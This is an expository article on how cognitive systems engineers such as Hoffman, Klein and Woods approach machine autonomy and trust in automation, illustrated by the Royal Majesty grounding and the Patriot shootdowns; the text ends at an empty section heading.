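# Cognitive systems engineers on explainable AI and machine autonomy

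## The researchers and the ideas they brought, to 2012

Cognitive systems engineering is the study and design of people and machines as one system doing mental work. It took shape in the early 1980s around control rooms and cockpits, where computers had begun to do tasks that operators used to do by hand. Most of its researchers are psychologists, and some are computer scientists. Since about 2012, a loose group of them, including Robert Hoffman, Gary Klein and David Woods, has applied its ideas to arguments about what it takes to explain an AI system to its users and what it means to call a machine autonomous. An accident at sea in 1995 illustrates the problems they study.

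### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

On the night of June 10, 1995, the *Royal Majesty*, a cruise ship with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island on its way from Bermuda to Boston. The officers on the bridge thought the ship was about 17 miles away, on course in the shipping lane. Nobody was hurt. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated and, in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), put the damage and lost revenue at about $7 million.

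About 34 hours earlier, within an hour of leaving port, the antenna cable had come away from the ship's GPS receiver. The receiver dated from a time when satellite coverage was patchy, and when it lost the signal it switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its last known position, compass heading and speed. The estimate did not correct for wind or current, so it became less accurate over time. The receiver signalled the change with one second of chirps, then showed the letters "DR" and "SOL" on a screen about three inches high, behind a curtain at the back of the bridge. In *On Your Watch*, a study of the accident from the crew's perspective, Lützhöft and Dekker (2002) point out that the letters were about a sixth the size of the position figures next to them.

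None of this reached the main console. The receiver flagged its data as invalid, but the autopilot did not read the flag, and the console kept showing positions that looked the same as before. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to the autopilot's manufacturer, calls this a "silent" failure. The autopilot also compared the GPS position with its own dead-reckoned estimate and sounded an alarm if the two diverged. Without the antenna, however, both positions came from the same compass and speed log, and the autopilot kept refreshing its estimate from the GPS, so the two agreed perfectly.

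There was better evidence outside the windows. The chief officer saw a radar target about where the buoy at the entrance to the lane should have been and assumed it was that buoy, though the glare of the setting sun kept him from seeing it. Later the lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, then blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged each report but did nothing. When the captain asked him whether he had seen the next buoy, he said yes, although he had not. He later testified that he had "checked the GPS and was on track".

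The NTSB named several causes: the officers' overreliance on the automation, the company's failure to train them in it, the design of the bridge system, and the second officer's inaction. Lützhöft and Dekker think the investigators still focus too much on what the officers should have done. They ask why each step made sense to the crew, given what they knew at the time. The second officer's false report about the buoy is the hardest part to explain this way, since nothing on the displays required him to make it. But a more honest officer would still have faced the same misleading console, and the next crew will too.

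### The people

Woods, at the Ohio State University, has studied such questions for decades in cockpits, operating rooms and control rooms. Hoffman is a psychologist at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) in Pensacola, where his research included how expert weather forecasters reason. Klein, also a psychologist, has spent his career studying experts under pressure, first at his own firm, Klein Associates, and later at MacroCognition LLC.

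Shane Mueller is a cognitive psychologist at Michigan Technological University. William Clancey came from computing. At Stanford he worked on programs that taught medical diagnosis from an expert system's rules (expert systems were an early kind of AI that ran on hand-written rules), and he later worked at NASA and IHMC. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*, he lists Hoffman, Klein and Mueller as his partners in the small team that brought the psychology of explanation to DARPA's Explainable AI program. Jeffrey Bradshaw and Matthew Johnson of IHMC build software agents and robots that work alongside people, and much of the group's thinking about autonomy comes from them.

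### People and machines as one system

Woods and the psychologist Erik Hollnagel proposed cognitive systems engineering as a change in the unit of study, from separate people and machines to the joint cognitive system. A joint cognitive system is people and machines studied as a single unit and judged by their combined performance. On the *Royal Majesty*, the GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, as its makers intended, the autopilot steered by the positions it received, and the officers plotted those positions on the chart every hour. Most of these parts had little wrong with them individually, but the bridge as a whole lost track of the ship's position.

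Developers often inspect the parts of a joint system one at a time. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, a report for NASA on airline cockpits, Woods and Sarter (1998) describe how designers respond to evidence of a breakdown between crew and automation by saying that the system "performed as designed" or that the crew behaved erratically. In a passage quoted in O'Reilly's *Ghosts in the machines*, Woods traces the habit to a picture of the machine as alone, "rapt in thought and action". If the joint system is what counts, a machine must do more than perform its own task well. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) ask for two further qualities: observability, which means that people can see what the machine is doing and what it will do next, and directability, which means that they can redirect it smoothly when they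 see a need.

The ideas about the human side came from naturalistic decision making, the study of how experienced people decide in real settings, under time pressure and uncertainty. Klein helped to found the field with studies of fire commanders in the 1980s. The commanders seldom compared options. They recognized the kind of fire they faced and acted on the first plan that looked workable. On this view, experts owe their skill largely to what they notice. In one case that Klein and colleagues published, a young Marine sergeant watching a stretch of desert saw an enemy tank take cover and reported it. A brigadier general watching the same desert knew that tanks tend not to operate alone, looked where the others were likely to be, and found the rest of a tank company and its command post. The general's advantage was his knowledge of tanks, so showing both men the same data on a display would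 not have removed it.

A mental model is a person's working understanding of how a system behaves, which they use to predict what it will do. The idea helps distinguish ignorance from inattention. According to Lützhöft and Dekker, the officers of the *Royal Majesty* knew what "DR" meant. They had seen it as a nuisance that lasted a few minutes when part of the ship's superstructure blocked the satellite signal, and none of them had imagined losing the signal for a day and a half. None had previously served on a ship with an integrated bridge system, and they had learned to use this one on the job in three weeks to a month. The owners did not buy the classroom and simulator training that the manufacturer offered. Lützhöft and Dekker also cite studies in which operators had faulty mental models and were largely unaware of it, so asking people whether they understand a machine may reveal little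 about whether they do.

### The Data/Frame model

*Making Sense of Sensemaking 2* (Klein, Moon and Hoffman, 2006) proposed a model of how people come to understand a puzzling situation and what makes them give up that understanding. The group still relies on this model. Sensemaking is the deliberate effort to understand events, and a frame is whatever structure a person uses to connect the facts, such as a story, a map or a diagnosis. In this account, people always start from some frame, "however minimal", and it affects which facts they notice.

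In rough outline, the process starts when a few striking facts, three or four at most, suggest a frame. The person uses the frame to look for more facts, which fill it out. When a fact does not fit, the person starts to question the frame. They may then explain the fact away and keep the frame, or replace the frame, sometimes after comparing it with a rival. The effort stops once the facts and the frame agree, and resumes at the next mismatch.

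Klein and three other colleagues gave a longer account of the model in 2007. It includes an example about two army helicopters that collided during a night exercise, which Commoncog's *How Experts Sensemake*, an article for business readers, reproduces in full. A staff officer, Captain B., knew at first only that it had been dark, and he suspected that night-vision goggles had led one pilot to drift into the other helicopter. When he heard that the weather had been bad, he supposed that they had flown into cloud. Then he learned that they had stayed below the clouds and that the rear one had been carrying a load on a sling, so he supposed instead that the weight had kept it from slowing in time.

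It still bothered him that the helicopter with a sling load was at the back, because it was less agile than the others and should have been in front. He followed this up and worked out the whole sequence. The wind had shifted, and the new approach included a U-turn that the crews had not rehearsed. The loaded helicopter had moved to the rear so that its cargo would still land in the right place. The lead helicopter went into the turn fast, the next two broke away, and the loaded one carried on and hit the leader.

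Captain B. replaced his frame each time the facts contradicted it, but the second officer of the *Royal Majesty* kept his. He continued to believe the ship was on track despite the lights, the missing buoy ("perhaps the radar did not reflect the buoy", he testified) and the discolored water. Keeping a frame is often right, since a forecaster who rebuilt the forecast around every faulty sensor would be useless. But the officer checked his frame against only one instrument, and that instrument was the source of the error.

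Hoffman, in *An Integrated Model of Macrocognitive Work and Trust in Automation* (2013), stresses that these steps form closed loops with no fixed start or finish. Surprise often starts them, but a person must already have some frame in mind to be surprised. He adds that anyone who works through a computer has to make sense of the machine as well as the world it shows. When Hoffman reexamined records of expert forecasters thinking through their work, he found that the forecasters tended to question a frame before they preserved it, as the model predicts. This is only modest support for the model, because the records were his own, he coded them in the model's categories, and a model whose loops can start anywhere rules out few sequences. The group has used the model mainly as a vocabulary for describing how understanding changes.

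### What automation does to work

Woods and Sarter repeatedly heard pilots of the first highly computerized airliners ask the same questions about the autopilot: "What is it doing now?" "Why did it do this?" "How did I get into this mode?" Woods and Sarter call the event behind these questions an automation surprise. It starts with a mismatch between what the crew thinks the system is set up to do and what it will do. The crew discovers the mismatch when the aircraft does something unexpected, such as flying through the altitude at which it should have leveled off. Crews rarely noticed the mismatch earlier from the displays, so they had less time to recover.

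Woods and Sarter found the risk greatest when a system acts without having just been given an instruction, its users have gaps in their mental models of it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Lützhöft and Dekker found all three conditions on the *Royal Majesty*. Woods and Sarter also saw such breakdowns in full-mission simulations and occasionally in everyday flying, where they mostly caused no harm. Accidents were rare, which they credited largely to the skill of pilots who had learned to work around the machine.

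A second finding is that when a machine takes over part of a job, the rest of the job changes too. Designers have long divided tasks using lists of what people do better and what machines do better. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra* (MABA-MABA abbreviates "men are better at, machines are better at"), Dekker and Woods (2002) argue that such lists cannot work, because automation transforms the practice it enters and forces people to adapt their skills and routines. The belief that a machine can replace a person without changing the rest of the work is called the substitution myth. At the least, someone now has to supervise the machine. On the *Royal Majesty*, the officers had come to fix the position by copying figures from the GPS to the chart, and they had a new duty that nobody had spelled out to them, which was to check that the receiver was still picking up satellite signals.

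The same effect occurs in cars. In *History and future of human-automation interaction* (2019), Janssen, Donker and colleagues describe the hope that drivers will give more attention to traffic when the car handles steering and speed. They cite a review which found that drivers instead become more likely to do things unrelated to driving, are less aware of the road and respond more slowly to alerts.

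The law of stretched systems, as Woods and his colleagues call it, holds that organizations run their systems at full capacity, so any improvement, including a helpful machine, soon goes into doing more work or doing it faster, and little remains as a margin of safety. Woods and Sarter describe this pattern in airline training. When training methods improve, economic pressure leads companies to shorten the training instead of using the same time to make pilots more proficient. People also seem to expect more automation to reduce spending on human expertise, although new automation keeps adding to what pilots need to know.

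"Law" is too strong a word for this claim, which rests on cases and interviews and gives no way to calculate how much of a gain will be absorbed by extra output. It still gives a reason to doubt any promise that a new tool will leave its users spare time to check it. Woods and Sarter observe that the work of dealing with a clumsy machine falls mostly at the moments when trouble is greatest and people are least able to take it on.

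### The two claims

This background led the group to two claims about AI. The first they developed was that autonomy belongs to a whole work system, meaning the people, machines, tasks and organization that together get a job done, and not to the machine alone. Bradshaw, Hoffman, Woods and Johnson gave this argument its best-known form in 2013 as a list of seven myths. The second claim was that people and machines work out an explanation together, over time and with effort from the person, so a machine cannot simply deliver one as a finished message. The group developed this claim chiefly during DARPA's program.

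## Seven objections to the idea of an autonomous system, 2012 to 2018

The list of seven myths was a response to the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). The board is a committee that independently advises the US Secretary of Defense. The Pentagon had asked it to find new ways to use autonomy "more aggressively" in military missions, anticipate the vulnerabilities this would create, and recommend how to overcome the obstacles.

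The board's task force concluded that the services underused the autonomy they already had, such as automatic takeoff and landing, or software that brings a drone back to base when it loses its radio link. It blamed poor design, badly coordinated research and the rush to send unmanned vehicles to war, which meant that troops often first learned to use them in combat. The task force was calling for more autonomy, and *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* (2012), from the Federation of American Scientists, reported its findings that way.

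But the task force also disliked how the Pentagon thought about autonomy. The services had spent a lot of time and money on competing definitions. The task force wrote that these failed because they treated autonomy as a "widget", a separate part of the machine, when it is a capability of the larger system, which includes the operators. Programs that aimed at clever machine functions had left gaps in the work around the machine, which the services had to fill with extra staff. The task force added that no fully autonomous systems exist, just as there are "no fully autonomous soldiers, sailors, airmen or Marines".

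It does not hold this view throughout the report. Elsewhere it counts any capability that people delegate to the machine as autonomous, which again treats autonomy as a property of the machine. Its pages on satellites also describe a range from limited to "full autonomy".

Murphy and Shields (2012), *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems*, a briefing by the task force's two chairs, lists David Woods as a member. A year later, he and three colleagues praised the task force's findings, which were partly his own.

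### The seven myths

That praise came in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), a short essay by Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues in a computing magazine. The essay contains no new data. In it, they list beliefs that they think mislead designers and their sponsors, starting with the belief that autonomy is one thing.

Bradshaw and colleagues point out that "autonomy" has two everyday senses. Self-sufficiency is the ability to manage without help, as when the French call an elderly person who can live alone *autonome*. Self-directedness is freedom from outside control, as in an autonomous region. A machine can have either without the other, and they plot the two against each other to show what goes wrong with each combination of high and low.

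| | Low self-sufficiency | High self-sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| **High self-directedness** | Over-trust | Not well understood |
| **Low self-directedness** | Burden on the operator | Under-reliance |

A machine in the bottom left corner can do little, and people have to run it. Designers hope to move it up the diagonal, giving it more freedom as it becomes more capable. If people leave it free to act in a situation beyond its competence, they have trusted it too much. The early Mars rovers are a possible example of the opposite error, trusting a machine too little. NASA did not fully trust them to act alone, and a mistake would have been very expensive, so a large team of engineers directed them closely and some of their abilities went unused. Whether this was an error is debatable, because nobody could go and free a stuck rover.

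A machine in the top right corner is capable and has the freedom to match, but people who work with it can still run into trouble if they cannot tell what it is doing, why, or when it will finish. Woods calls such a machine "strong silent automation".

The second myth is that an ordered scale of levels of autonomy can guide the development of autonomous machines. The paper rejects this partly because a single mission involves many functions, and people and machines may divide each one differently at the same moment.

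The next objection is to the idea that autonomy is a widget. Bradshaw and colleagues take this objection directly from the task force. They argue that autonomy describes how a machine, its work and the situation interact, so nobody can buy it as a part. The task force had in mind buyers who expected to fix a badly designed vehicle by adding some autonomy.

The fourth myth is that "autonomous systems are autonomous". An ordinary household thermostat works very well without help because its job is so narrow, but it would not work outdoors in Antarctica. Every machine has a competence envelope, the range of situations in which it performs well, and its designers' assumptions set the limits of that range. People have limits too. Even a Navy SEAL, who seems the model of an autonomous worker, depends on his team for things no one person can do, and the team depends on the rest of the Navy.

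The fifth myth is that a fully autonomous machine would no longer need to collaborate with people. Bradshaw and colleagues trace this to projects where people were out of reach. NASA's Remote Agent, for example, was software for distant spacecraft, and signals from Earth would have arrived too late to deal with an urgent problem. Researchers then pursued the same independence for machines that work among people, often to save on salaries. The US Navy based one program on the belief that more capable machines would let it run large ships with smaller crews. Bradshaw and colleagues reply that the hardest deployments to that date, including military drones, underwater vehicles and disaster robots, all relied on expert people. They suggest that little could be more troublesome in fast-moving group work than a colleague who is excellent alone but cannot coordinate with anyone. They concede that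 some factory jobs can be done without people.

An Atlantic Council analysis of the Predator drone and the Navy's five-inch gun gives some support to the objection about crew sizes. It found that automation can cut the staff of a particular system while the work moves to technical support elsewhere.

The sixth myth is that machines can substitute for people or multiply what people can do. This is Dekker and Woods's substitution myth again, with everyday examples. Writing an essay on a computer is faster than writing it with a pencil, but it takes different skills and requires power. The owner of a household robot has to set its goals and check its progress. The paper also predicted that machines would stay much less general than people "for the foreseeable future", a prediction that the AI agents of the 2020s have tested.

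The last objection is to the belief that full autonomy is possible and always desirable. The authors answer the claim that it is always desirable with a table comparing what designers promise with what users get, summarized below.

| Promise | What happens |
|---|---|
| The machine takes over a task and performance improves | People's roles and practices change |
| It frees people from work | It creates new mental work, often at the worst moment |
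| It directs attention to the right answer | People have more to keep track of |
| People need to know less | They need new knowledge and skills |
| It works on its own | It has to coordinate with people and other machines |
| People need the same feedback as before | Their new roles call for new kinds of feedback |
| It makes the system more flexible | Extra options and modes open new paths to failure |
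| It reduces human error | New errors arise between people and machines |

The table draws on a 1997 handbook chapter by Sarter, Woods and Charles Billings, which predates most of the robots and drones under discussion. The right-hand column lists things that have happened, but it doesn't show how often they happen or whether the gains outweighed them.

### The Patriot shootdowns

In *Myths of Automation, Part 2*, Hoffman, Hawley and Bradshaw (2014) applied the argument to a fatal case involving the Patriot, the Army's missile system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s.

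The Patriot can operate in semi-automatic mode, where a person must authorize each shot, or in automatic mode, where the system fires unless a person stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recounts that an engineer told him the logic for the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works in lower and more crowded air, where it is much easier to misidentify an object. When the Army first fielded the Patriot, the guidance was not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi ballistic missiles came in too fast for people to control each shot.

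On March 23, 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile system classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars, and shot it down, killing both crew members. Commanders then had their units keep the launchers on standby so that someone could check a target before firing, but left the system in automatic mode. About ten days later, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to find, the interceptor's seeker picked up a Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor killed its pilot.

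These two incidents made up 18 percent of the 11 Patriot engagements that US units fought in that campaign, according to Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software's part in military accidents, counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements because it includes an American F-16 that destroyed a Patriot battery after the battery's radar locked onto the plane. Both shares are high, but the errors were very rare relative to the number of chances to misidentify a friend. The Defense Science Board's *Patriot System Performance* (2005) reports that coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot units, giving millions of such chances. In the other nine engagements, Patriot units engaged every enemy missile that threatened a defended area, and none of those missiles did any damage.

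The general in charge of the Army's air defense school suspected the crews of a "lack of vigilance" and asked Hawley's laboratory to look into it. Hawley's team put most of the blame on the system and on how the Army had trained and staffed its crews. Tests going back to the 1980s had shown that the system misclassified what it tracked, but the developers had not properly fixed this, and the warnings never reached the crews' training. The Army drilled the crews in routines and taught them to trust the machine. After 1991 it had also cut their training and staffed the system with less experienced people. Hoffman, Hawley and Bradshaw paraphrase one officer as explaining that the Army had thought automation did not need well-trained crews. An Army briefing from 2003, before the laboratory started work, supports part of this. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire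 problems* (2003) quotes the briefing as finding that 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had let some of the officers' skills in keeping track of aircraft atrophy.

Hawley writes that an automated system in the hands of a poorly trained crew "is a de facto fully automated system". The actual amount of human control can change with the crew even when the hardware and the rules stay the same. This is a good reason to treat autonomy as a property of the work system, and it supports the 2013 paper better than most of the paper's own examples.

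The case also shows a limit of the two-axis diagram. In automatic mode, the Patriot was good at intercepting ballistic missiles but poor at recognizing friendly aircraft, so it belonged in two corners of the diagram. After the second shootdown, the Air Force forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defense. Hawley thinks this removed the Patriot from combat, since a ballistic missile seldom leaves time to ask. Luckily, no more missiles came. In the diagram's terms, commanders had gone directly from over-trust to under-reliance.

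Other investigators rank the causes differently. The Defense Science Board's 2005 task force ranked the electronic system for telling friend from foe first. That system had performed badly in training exercises for years, and a broken identification device is almost purely a widget problem. The task force ranked poor sharing of information between air defense systems second and largely automatic operation third. It warned that the data were often too limited to identify exact causes.

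*Machine Failing* traces the trouble mainly to procurement. The Army and its contractor, Raytheon, developed the software in a fixed sequence and heard from operators only at the end, when changing the design was too expensive. This account is compatible with most of what Hawley says, and the study relies on him heavily, but they disagree about the remedy. Hoffman, Hawley and Bradshaw want crews with much deeper expertise. According to *Machine Failing*, better crews would probably not have helped much, because the identification faults left them too little time and information to overrule the machine. To support their remedy, Hoffman and his coauthors can point to a trial of expertise-focused training with members of one Patriot unit. They call the results positive but give no figures.

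*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says that in some of the incidents the Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. This is hard to reconcile with Hawley's emphasis on the automatic mode, although it fits his remark about untrained crews. CSET also compares the Patriot with Aegis, a similar system that the Navy runs with a strong preference for human judgment. Human control did not prevent errors there either. In 1988 the crew of the *Vincennes*, an Aegis ship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. According to CSET, Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending.

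### The case to military buyers

Hoffman, Sarter, Johnson and Hawley (2018) brought the argument to military buyers in *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They single out the beliefs that automation reduces staffing needs, training needs and errors. They answer that operators take on the extra work of monitoring the machine and coordinating with it, that they need to be highly trained for this work, and that even well-meant systems cause problems nobody anticipated.

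The restatement is better for dropping most of the discussion of what autonomy means. A buyer can check whether a ship sailed with the small crew its designers promised. Hoffman, Hawley and Bradshaw had already proposed in 2014 that the whole work system, including crews, be tested and costed before the technology is bought.

Buyers may not all believe these myths. Lin (2026), in *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, attributes part of the military's optimism to wishful thinking and a "can-do" culture, but also to program managers who misrepresent their projects to win resources. A manager who overstates the savings on purpose does not hold a mistaken belief, so a list of misconceptions will not change what he does, though an audit might.

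### Claims about words and claims about work

The 2013 paper mixes two kinds of claim. Three are about how to use the word "autonomy", namely that it has two senses, that it is not a component and that nothing is fully autonomous. No accident could refute these claims, and the Patriot shootdowns do not prove them. Three others are empirical and can be false in a particular case, namely that automation creates new work, that it requires more skill and that it rarely lets an organization manage with fewer people.

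The authors chose their cases largely because something had gone wrong. The task force's report includes some cases that went well. The Naval Research Laboratory had a completely automated ground station for small satellites, and its satellite operations at Blossom Point had been largely automated for several years. The paper does not tally such successes for comparison with the failures.

The group's evidence also doesn't show that full autonomy is undesirable, because most of it concerns partial automation with a human monitor. Hawley describes this as a "dangerous middle ground" between manual control and automation that needs no watching, and argues that people are very bad at watching a reliable machine for hours and then stepping in. Someone could accept all of this evidence and conclude that the machine should do the whole job. A case against full autonomy would need evidence about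 machines good enough to be left alone, and in 2013 there were few to study outside narrow tasks.

The paper's main reason for saying that "no system is fully autonomous" is that no entity can "perform competently in every task and situation". This is true, but only because the standard is impossible for anything to meet, including people, and nobody who sells an autonomous drone promises to meet it. A University of Colorado page of the same title lists the fourth myth as the belief that autonomous systems are "fully" autonomous, a word missing from the original heading. Adding that word makes the objection safe but rather empty, while leaving it out makes the objection too strong, since the authors grant the thermostat "an admirable degree" of both kinds of autonomy within its job. The objection has the same problem with the Seal, who depends on his team but is still autonomous in a way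 that a recruit who has to ask before every step is not.

The paper's own two axes, self-sufficiency and self-directedness, are more useful than the slogan. No machine can be completely self-sufficient, but a designer can easily make one completely self-directed by leaving out any means of intervening. Hawley defines autonomy this way, as full control by the machine with no human guidance or ability to intervene. The task force gave a different reason for its version of the slogan: humans supervise all systems to some degree. That described military practice in 2012, but a designer could make it false. The task force hoped to calm commanders' fears of uncontrolled machines, but someone worried about a machine that nobody can stop will not be reassured to hear that no machine is competent at everything.

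### Autonomy as an engineering term

The best case for keeping the word comes from situations where people cannot help the machine. Radio works poorly under the sea, and the task force itself wrote that the limits on communication there practically force designers to give underwater vehicles more autonomy. An engineer planning such a mission has to know what the vehicle can do without human help, and for how long. Hawley makes a similar case for air defense. He favors near-autonomous operation when many ballistic missiles arrive at once, because operators who insist on approving each shot will be overwhelmed.

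Computer scientists had found the term useful well before the Pentagon's review. Sviatoslav Brainov and Henry Hexmoor treated it as a matter of degree, measuring how independent a software agent is of its surroundings or its group. Michael Luck and colleagues reserved it for agents that generate their own goals. Bradshaw and colleagues cite both and interpret Luck's definition as a belief in self-sufficiency. This seems wrong, because setting one's own goals sounds more like self-direction, and it may be a third property that the diagram doesn't include.

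The Pentagon continued to use the word "autonomy" freely. Jon Bornstein, who led its autonomy research community, presented a research portfolio under that heading in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (2015). He adopted the 2012 task force's definition of autonomy as a capability that makes a particular action automatic or, within set boundaries, "self-governing". The Defense Science Board returned to the subject in a study led by Ruth David and Paul Nielsen and titled simply *Autonomy* (Zenko, *The Pentagon Plans for Autonomous Systems*). The study was to identify obstacles to greater use of autonomy in every domain of warfare. The abstract in Llorens, *Defense Science Board Summer Study on Autonomy*, lists the benefits it found: fewer troops in danger, quicker and better decisions when time is short, and missions that would otherwise be impossible. The abstract also acknowledges "potential perils".

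Bradshaw and colleagues are closer to these defenders than their title suggests. They refer to "autonomous capabilities" throughout and end by asking for machines that are both better at working with others and more independent when unsupervised work is desirable or necessary. Their objection is strongest against the phrase "autonomous system" when it is used without stating the task, the conditions or who can intervene. Bornstein's definition already requires the task and conditions, since it refers to a particular action and set boundaries, but it leaves out the people who have to step in when the machine reaches those boundaries.

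## Trust as a continuing process, from 2013

People who have to step in when a machine reaches its limits must first notice that it has. Automation researchers mostly discuss this as a question of trust. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, use the *Royal Majesty* as an example of misuse, in which people rely on a machine when they should not. Their example of disuse, the opposite error, is some paper mill operators' rejection of automated controllers that could have helped them.

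### Trust as an attitude

Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) still calls this definition widely accepted. Calling trust an attitude separates it from reliance, which is a behavior. An operator who trusts an autopilot may fly by hand because engaging it would take too long, and an overworked operator may use a machine they doubt.

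Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do. Suppose a program that predicts whether a storm will bring hail is right about 75 percent of the time. A forecaster who expects that accuracy has calibrated trust. One who expects 95 percent overtrusts the program and will follow too many bad predictions, while one who expects 50 percent distrusts it and will reject good ones.

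But a program's accuracy can vary widely around its average. Suppose it is right about 90 percent of storms over the plains and 60 percent over the mountains, with equal numbers of storms in each. A forecaster who expects 75 percent everywhere is right about the average but off by 15 points in each region. If her own judgment is right 70 percent of the time in both regions, she will be right 75 percent of the time by following the program everywhere, and 80 percent by following it only over the plains.

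Lee and See anticipated this. Besides calibration, they ask for specificity, meaning that trust should differ between a machine's functions and change with the situation. They also ask for resolution, meaning that large differences in capability should produce large differences in trust. Designers can help by showing people how well the machine has performed, how it works and what it was built to do.

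### From trust to trusting

Hoffman, Johnson, Bradshaw and Underbrink replied in 2013 in an essay also titled *Trust in Automation*. They prefer the verb "trusting", because people's trust in a machine keeps changing as events unfold and depends on the task and the situation. At any moment, a user has good reasons for some of their trust and bad reasons for the rest, and the same goes for their mistrust. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* had good reason to trust their receiver's positions while it had a signal, but not to trust it to warn them clearly when it lost one.

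The two sides are closer than this exchange suggests. Much of the reply had appeared four years earlier in *The Dynamics of Trust in Cyberdomains*, an essay on computer security by Hoffman, John Lee and colleagues (2009). Lee was also first author of the 2004 review, which already treats trust as something that depends on a person's history with the machine. Its main diagram shows reliance producing new information that changes trust. When Hoffman complained in 2013 that existing models "regard trust as a state", he cited Lee and See among his examples, which seems unfair to them.

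Lee and See's goal is for trust to match the machine's capabilities, but Hoffman and his coauthors doubt that any match will last, so they want people to be able to keep checking it. In *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues write that this effort should not aim at "single stable states" or at some fixed value of trust.

The 2009 essay gives a good reason to worry when people do not keep checking their trust in a machine. Their reliance on it tends to stay the same as their trust rises or falls, and then change abruptly. Sometimes they can see how well the machine performs only while they are relying on it. A forecaster who gives up on the hail program after a bad spring may therefore never learn that its developers fixed it in the summer.

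### The modes of trusting

The 2013 essay distinguishes several modes of trusting. In the default mode, a user accepts an output without thinking about it, perhaps just because a computer produced it. Deliberate trusting rests on reasons the user has looked for. Expert trusting comes with long practice, when the user knows many of a machine's quirks and allows for them while working. In the negative modes, the user expects the machine to fail or mislead. Trusting can also be absolute, holding in all circumstances, or contingent, holding only for certain tasks or conditions.

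These modes can coexist in one person. A forecaster may accept the time on her screen by default, trust the hail program only over the plains, and expect the office's new software to crash. The 2009 essay adds "swift trust", which occurs when urgency forces a person to assume the machine is acting correctly. For example, a Patriot crew with seconds to respond to a ballistic missile has little time for any other kind of trust.

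The same essay reports that when researchers asked expert weather forecasters whether they trusted their technology, many immediately answered, "Never!" Hoffman and colleagues call this attitude antitrust, the certainty that the technology will fail at some point and need a workaround. These forecasters would score at the bottom of a trust rating scale, even though they used the technology every day. Their answer makes more sense as a policy of always checking the technology than as a low estimate of how often it is right.

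### Active exploration for trusting

Hoffman and his coauthors call the remedy "active exploration for trusting". The operator forms a hypothesis about when the machine is reliable, tests it by probing the machine, and then adjusts how much to rely on the machine. One aim, according to the 2018 paper, is to learn to anticipate recommendations that look trustworthy but aren't, including some made when the machine is working as it should.

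For example, suppose a weather forecaster comes on shift at dawn after a clear, still night and finds a band of strong echoes on the radar. They could be rain, or they could be reflections from hills and buildings, because on such nights a layer of cool air near the ground can bend the radar beam downward. If the echoes are rain, the satellite image should show cloud, the rain gauges underneath should be filling, and the echoes should drift with the wind and remain visible when the beam tilts higher. She finds no cloud and dry gauges, and the echoes stay put and vanish at the higher tilt. This gives her good reason to mistrust the lowest beam on clear, still mornings, but not during an afternoon thunderstorm.

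A week later, a distant gauge records steady rain where the radar shows nothing. The radar is working properly, as it was the week before, but its beam gets higher above the ground with distance, so it can pass over shallow rain clouds far from the station. She learns that a blank screen at long range does not mean dry weather.

Her checks are informative because the gauges and the satellite do not depend on the radar, whereas the *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot compared two positions that came from the same instruments.

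Operators cannot always explore a system as easily as a forecaster can check an echo. A Patriot crew, for example, cannot fire a missile to see what happens. Rare failures are also hard to find by sampling. If a system fails once in 1,000 cases, someone who checks 100 cases at random has only about a 10 percent chance of seeing a failure. To do better, the operator needs some idea of where to look, which may have to come from training or from the developers.

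Hoffman and colleagues describe a hypothetical user who starts out skeptical of an image classifier and comes to trust it after a good explanation. The classifier then makes a mistake that no person would make, and the user starts to doubt everything it produces. After further explanations and more experimenting, the user relies on it again where that makes sense. A single trust rating at the end would not capture these changes.

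### Making sense of the world and the machine

Hoffman's 2013 model combines the Data/Frame account of sensemaking with Klein's account of replanning, which he calls "flexecution". Klein argues that people facing a messy problem clarify and change their goal while pursuing it, as well as adjusting their plans.

Hoffman applies both accounts to the world and to the technology, which gives four activities. The forecaster is making sense of the world when she asks whether it is raining, and of the technology when she asks whether the echoes are false. She acts on her task when she changes the forecast, and on the technology when she tilts the beam. Hoffman locates trust in the interplay between the two kinds of sensemaking, and reliance in the interplay between the two kinds of action. Researchers can label each step in a record of someone's reasoning as one of these activities and follow how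 trust and reliance change.

When Hoffman reexamined the weather forecasters' records, he also found cases in which they made major changes to their plans because they had good reason to mistrust the technology. They often stopped to make sense of it, especially the radar. Hoffman found that this thinking about the technology seemed to "mesh seamlessly" with their thinking about the weather.

He calls this a hypothesis that needs further study, and he gives no counts. The forecasters were also experts who had long known their equipment's weaknesses. An officer who had learned an integrated bridge in a few weeks might well lose track of the ship while working out what the console was doing. If so, the result is better evidence about expertise than about trust.

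### Emergence and responsivity

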